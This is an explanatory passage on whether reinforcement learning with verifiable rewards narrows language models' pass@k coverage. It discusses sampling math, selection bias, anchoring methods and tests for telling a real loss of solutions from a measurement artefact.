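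Rare successes also matter for further training, since RL can reinforce only what a model samples. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) therefore uses pass@k to measure what RL could still teach a model. But lucky guesses can inflate that measure. For health-record questions with only a few possible labels, *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter "Reliable Pass@k", which also requires the model to be fairly certain of its answer. Low scores suggest that the model needs supervised training first.

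The clearest case for counting rare successes is search with a reliable checker, such as a proof assistant that verifies every step. A model with a 1% success rate needs 100 attempts on average, which may be reasonable for a proof that nobody has found. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that extra sampling helps precisely on problems a model solves only occasionally, so training that removes those successes makes a model less useful for search even if its pass@1 improves.

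The checker has to be very accurate, though. Suppose it accepts every correct response and 1% of wrong ones. About 96% of the responses it accepts are correct when the success rate is 20%, but that share falls to about half at a success rate of 1% and to about 9% at 0.1%.

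## How to tell a real loss of coverage from a measurement artefact

Lucky guesses, weak checkers and unequal sampling settings can all make a base model look better at large k than it is. Training could also remove some solutions, and Yang's larger experiments showed crossovers that noise cannot explain. RLVR could plausibly cause such a loss on the rarely solved problems that determine pass@k at large k.

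### How training can lose solutions it rarely samples

If a model solves a problem with probability w on each attempt, a group of G training responses contains no correct one with probability (1 − w)^G. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate w | Groups with no correct response | Chance of a success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 40% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 66.3% | over 99% |
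| 10% | 43.0% | over 99% |

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a tester who draws 256 responses will usually count the problem as solved, but 12 out of 13 training groups for that problem will contain only failures. In the longest run by Yue and colleagues, each of the 2,000 training problems came up about 29 times. A problem whose success rate stayed at 1% had a 10% chance of never getting a correct response during training. At 0.2%, the chance was 63%.

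When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, GRPO gets no signal from that group, so the group doesn't directly lower the success rate on that problem. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, and updates on other problems keep making its usual methods more likely. A method that works on only a few hard problems can become rarer before training rewards it.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, observed this in very small language models trained on 9 million puzzle games. In a typical game, the player must open a chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works on 80% of attempts, but on a few chests it never works and the player needs the hammer. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. None of 90 RL runs learned to switch to the hammer when at most 1 in 232 such decisions in the original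 games showed the switch. RL also reduced the small probability that the base model gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

The researchers computed these probabilities exactly, so sampling noise and lucky guesses cannot explain the loss. But the loss was modest. Halving a small success rate doubles the number of samples needed for the same pass@k, but the problem remains solvable. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. A run had a 50% chance of learning it when about 35 groups were expected to contain a successful switch. That number changed with the learning rate and model size, so it can't be applied to large language models.

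Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, but they help less if the total number of responses is fixed. In the puzzle experiments, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little. Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32 without reducing the number of problems per step. Pass@128 improved, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They stopped the run after 220 steps to save computation, so some of the improvement may have come from shorter training.

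Rare methods can also disappear on problems that the model often solves. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the probability that a group contains both right and wrong responses but no example of a particular rare solution:

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N,

where N is the group size, μ is the model's success rate and τ is the probability of the rare solution. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the result is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Such a group reinforces the common solutions and leaves out the rare one. This hardly affects pass@k on that problem, but another problem might need the rare method.

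Plyusov and colleagues also found that pass@k can fall on mazes with only one correct route each. Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer can't explain the drop, because the answer to each maze is the route itself.

### Choosing and scoring problems with the same samples

If this account is right, the problems lost in training should mainly be those that the base model solves rarely, but not too rarely. Checking this requires sorting problems by the base model's success rate. Using the same samples for sorting and scoring can make a loss appear where none exists.

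Suppose 1,000 problems each have a success rate of 1 in 256, and a training run changes nothing. With 256 responses per problem, the base model solves about 633. The tester then gives the trained model only those 633 problems, again with 256 responses each, and it solves about 63% of them, or 401. It appears to have lost 232 problems, a drop of 37 points, although the two models are identical. The base model scores 100% on these problems only because the tester selected the ones it had solved.

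The bias reverses for the 367 problems the base model failed, because the trained model would solve about 232 of them. A tester would conclude that training had shrunk coverage if they reported only the lost problems, or expanded it if they reported only the gained ones.

The remedy is to draw two separate sets of responses from the base model, one to select the problems and one to score them. In this example, both models would then score 63% on the selected problems. Average pass@k over a whole benchmark doesn't have this bias, because nobody selects problems by their results.

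Yue and colleagues used one set of samples per model to list the AIME24 problems each model solved. If the base model's four extra problems each had a success rate of 1 in 1,024, a second run of the base model would miss one or two of them on average.

### Zhou's comparison by class of problem

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Todd Zhou avoids this bias by using separate samples. He trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH under three random seeds. He then sorted 3,000 problems into four classes, using 256 responses per problem from the base model:

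- Solved-easy problems have a success rate above 60%.
- Reachable problems have a success rate between 10% and 60%.
- Boundary problems have a success rate below 10% but more than a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, which requires a success rate above about 0.2%.
- Out-of-reach problems have a lower success rate than that.

He scored each model with a fresh set of 256 responses per problem.

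Zhou also tried to prevent the loss. For each training problem, he drew eight responses from a frozen copy of the base model. If at least one was correct, GRPO trained on the problem as usual. If all eight were wrong, he replaced the GRPO update with a penalty for moving away from the base model's token probabilities on that problem. This rule, which he calls per-problem base anchoring, protected about 70% of the training problems.

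| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems | Boundary problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | | |
| GRPO | 25.1 ± 0.9 | 68.3 ± 0.7 | −39 ± 3 | 654 ± 35 |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0 ± 0.8 | 73.0 ± 0.6 | +2 ± 2 | 91 ± 18 |

The pass@1 and pass@256 columns are for the Omni-MATH test set, and the other two are for the 3,000 sorted problems. The ranges are standard deviations across seeds. On the test set, GRPO's pass@256 was only 0.8 points below the base model's, which is weak evidence of an overall loss. On MATH500, GRPO scored 97.2% and the base model 96.2%. The case for a real loss therefore depends on the 39-point fall in the boundary class.

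Anchoring almost eliminated that fall. Protecting a random 70% of problems instead left a 24-point fall, and stopping GRPO at step 300 left a 16-point fall with no loss in pass@1. Each control was a single run, but they suggest that less training alone doesn't explain anchoring's benefit.

Some of Zhou's figures are hard to reconcile. He reports 654 lost problems in the boundary class but only 201 across all classes in another table, and he doesn't explain the difference. He gives no separate count of losses for the other three classes. His scores for the base model and the first GRPO seed also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks, even though he reports 1,000 training updates and their matching model had only 150. This match makes it unsafe to treat Zhou's results as an independent replication, although he describes them all as direct measurements.

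Another weakness is that the checker accepts any response with the right final answer. A problem that the base model guesses correctly once in 300 attempts falls in the boundary class, and drawing fresh samples doesn't remove it, because the model will keep guessing correctly at about the same rate. Anchoring would preserve these guesses along with genuine solutions.

Guessing is a less likely explanation for problems with success rates of 5% or 10%, unless they have very few plausible answers. It also can't easily explain why anchoring raised pass@1 by almost 4 points. If its figures are sound, the study is fairly good evidence that training can remove rare correct answers, but weaker evidence that those answers came from valid reasoning. To check the reasoning, someone would have to read the base model's correct responses to the lost problems.

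Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer some separate support in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also trained a version only on problems for which all eight responses were wrong. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. They gave each wrong response a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group average, so the model still learned from an all-wrong group to avoid what it had just tried. They again checked only answers, and they accepted a response if any of its boxed expressions was correct, so a model could get several guesses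 per response by boxing several candidates.

### How small changes in single steps alter pass@k

Training can also change coverage by making the individual steps of a solution more or less reliable, without adding or removing a whole method. The table shows the effect on a problem with five steps that succeed independently at the same rate.

| Success rate per step | All five steps right | pass@128 |
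|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.10% | 12% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 27% |
| 35% | 0.53% | 49% |
| 70% | 17% | over 99% |

A change of five points per step can therefore roughly halve or double pass@128. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains on their artificial algebra problems to this effect. Across their models, the correlation between the product of the measured step success rates and success on the whole chain ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

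Those gains are unlikely to come from guessing. In one of the four systems, the model adds two three-letter codes letter by letter, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so that BCZ plus BAB is CCA. There are 17,576 possible answers, so 128 uniform guesses would include the right one 0.7% of the time.

Selection can't explain the gains that Wang and colleagues found either. They chose problems that the starting model had failed 128 times, which favours the trained model, but they counted a gain only if the trained model then succeeded in at least 16 of 128 attempts. A model with a success rate of 2.3%, about the highest consistent with 128 failures, would succeed that often in fewer than one in a million sets of 128 attempts.

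In the same experiments, Llama and Gemma models also became worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while Qwen models mostly did not. Some decline would appear even with no real change, because skills that score unusually high in one test tend to score lower in the next. That effect should have applied to Qwen too, so part of the loss in the other models is probably real. A decline in one common operation lowers the success rate of every longer problem that uses it.

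It is less clear how well this account fits competition mathematics. A model can notice and correct an error, as the base model tried to do on the Aimeville problem, and the hard part may be finding the right approach rather than carrying out known steps.

### What each explanation predicts

Four tests can help distinguish a real loss from an artefact.

| Test | If training removed solutions | If the gap is an artefact |
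|---|---|---|
| Use tasks with more possible answers | The gap persists even when guessing is hopeless | A gap caused by guessing shrinks |
| Draw fresh samples for problems chosen in advance | The gap persists | A gap caused by noise or selection shrinks |
| Give each model its best temperature at each k | The gap persists | A gap caused by the settings shrinks |
| Check the reasoning more strictly | The gap persists | A gap caused by faulty reasoning shrinks |

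Results on hard-to-guess tasks are mixed. Yue and colleagues found crossovers in programming, but other RL-trained models kept their lead. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model writes program specifications, which a computer checks by running them. The RL-trained model was compared with its starting model, which had already been fine-tuned on examples. Within 256 attempts, only the RL-trained model solved 33 of the 300 problems, and only the starting model solved one other, a difference far too large to be chance. The RL-trained model's lead narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points between k = 128 and k = 256, and might narrow further with more attempts.

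Retesting with fresh samples and larger benchmarks has eliminated some apparent crossovers and confirmed others, as in Yang's experiments. Many reported gaps are too small to interpret without such a check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 as evidence that RL reduces the range of problems a model can solve, but on its 30-problem test this is a fall from 20 solved problems to 19.

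The evidence on temperature is incomplete. Matching the two models' entropy did not remove the base model's lead, but it does not necessarily give each model its best temperature. On Zhou's account, a higher temperature won't restore a solution once training has pushed its probability close to zero, but he lists this prediction as still to be tested. If a higher temperature did restore the missing solutions, training would have made them rarer at the usual temperature without removing them.

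The strongest hint of an artefact so far is that the crossover on AIME disappeared when Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning. But a gap that shrinks under a stricter check could still reflect a real loss, because the judge may have wrongly rejected the base model's untidy solutions.

Combining these tests would be more convincing than using any one alone, because a test can remove one source of error and leave another. Zhou's separate samples, for example, address selection but not guessing. Testers could use a thousand or more problems with open-ended answers, tune each model's temperature on a separate set of problems, and have graders check the rare successes without knowing which model wrote them. Nobody appears to have done all of this for one pair of models.

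### Beyond open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters

Most of the evidence comes from small or medium-sized open models. The main experiments by Yue and colleagues used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, although their conference slides also list 72 billion as a tested size. Zhou used a single 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues used models of 3 to 12 billion, and the puzzle models had at most 85 million.

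The test of Magistral-Medium is the main attempt to go further. Mistral trained the model by reinforcement learning alone, so distillation doesn't complicate the comparison. According to the slides, the experiment is preliminary and the conclusion "currently holds" for highly capable models near the frontier. Magistral-Medium fit that description in mid-2025, but newer models have since overtaken it.

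The trained model's advantage narrowed as k grew, but this would happen whenever two models can eventually solve the same problems. The result is therefore better evidence that RLVR added little coverage than that it removed any. The test also used AIME24, a small benchmark whose answers can be guessed.

Larger training runs could raise or lower coverage. More training gives rare solutions more chances to be rewarded, as it did in the puzzle experiments, but pass@256 fell during the longer runs by Yue and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues. Which happens probably depends on whether the extra training includes new problems that the model can sometimes solve, or mostly repeats problems it already solves reliably.
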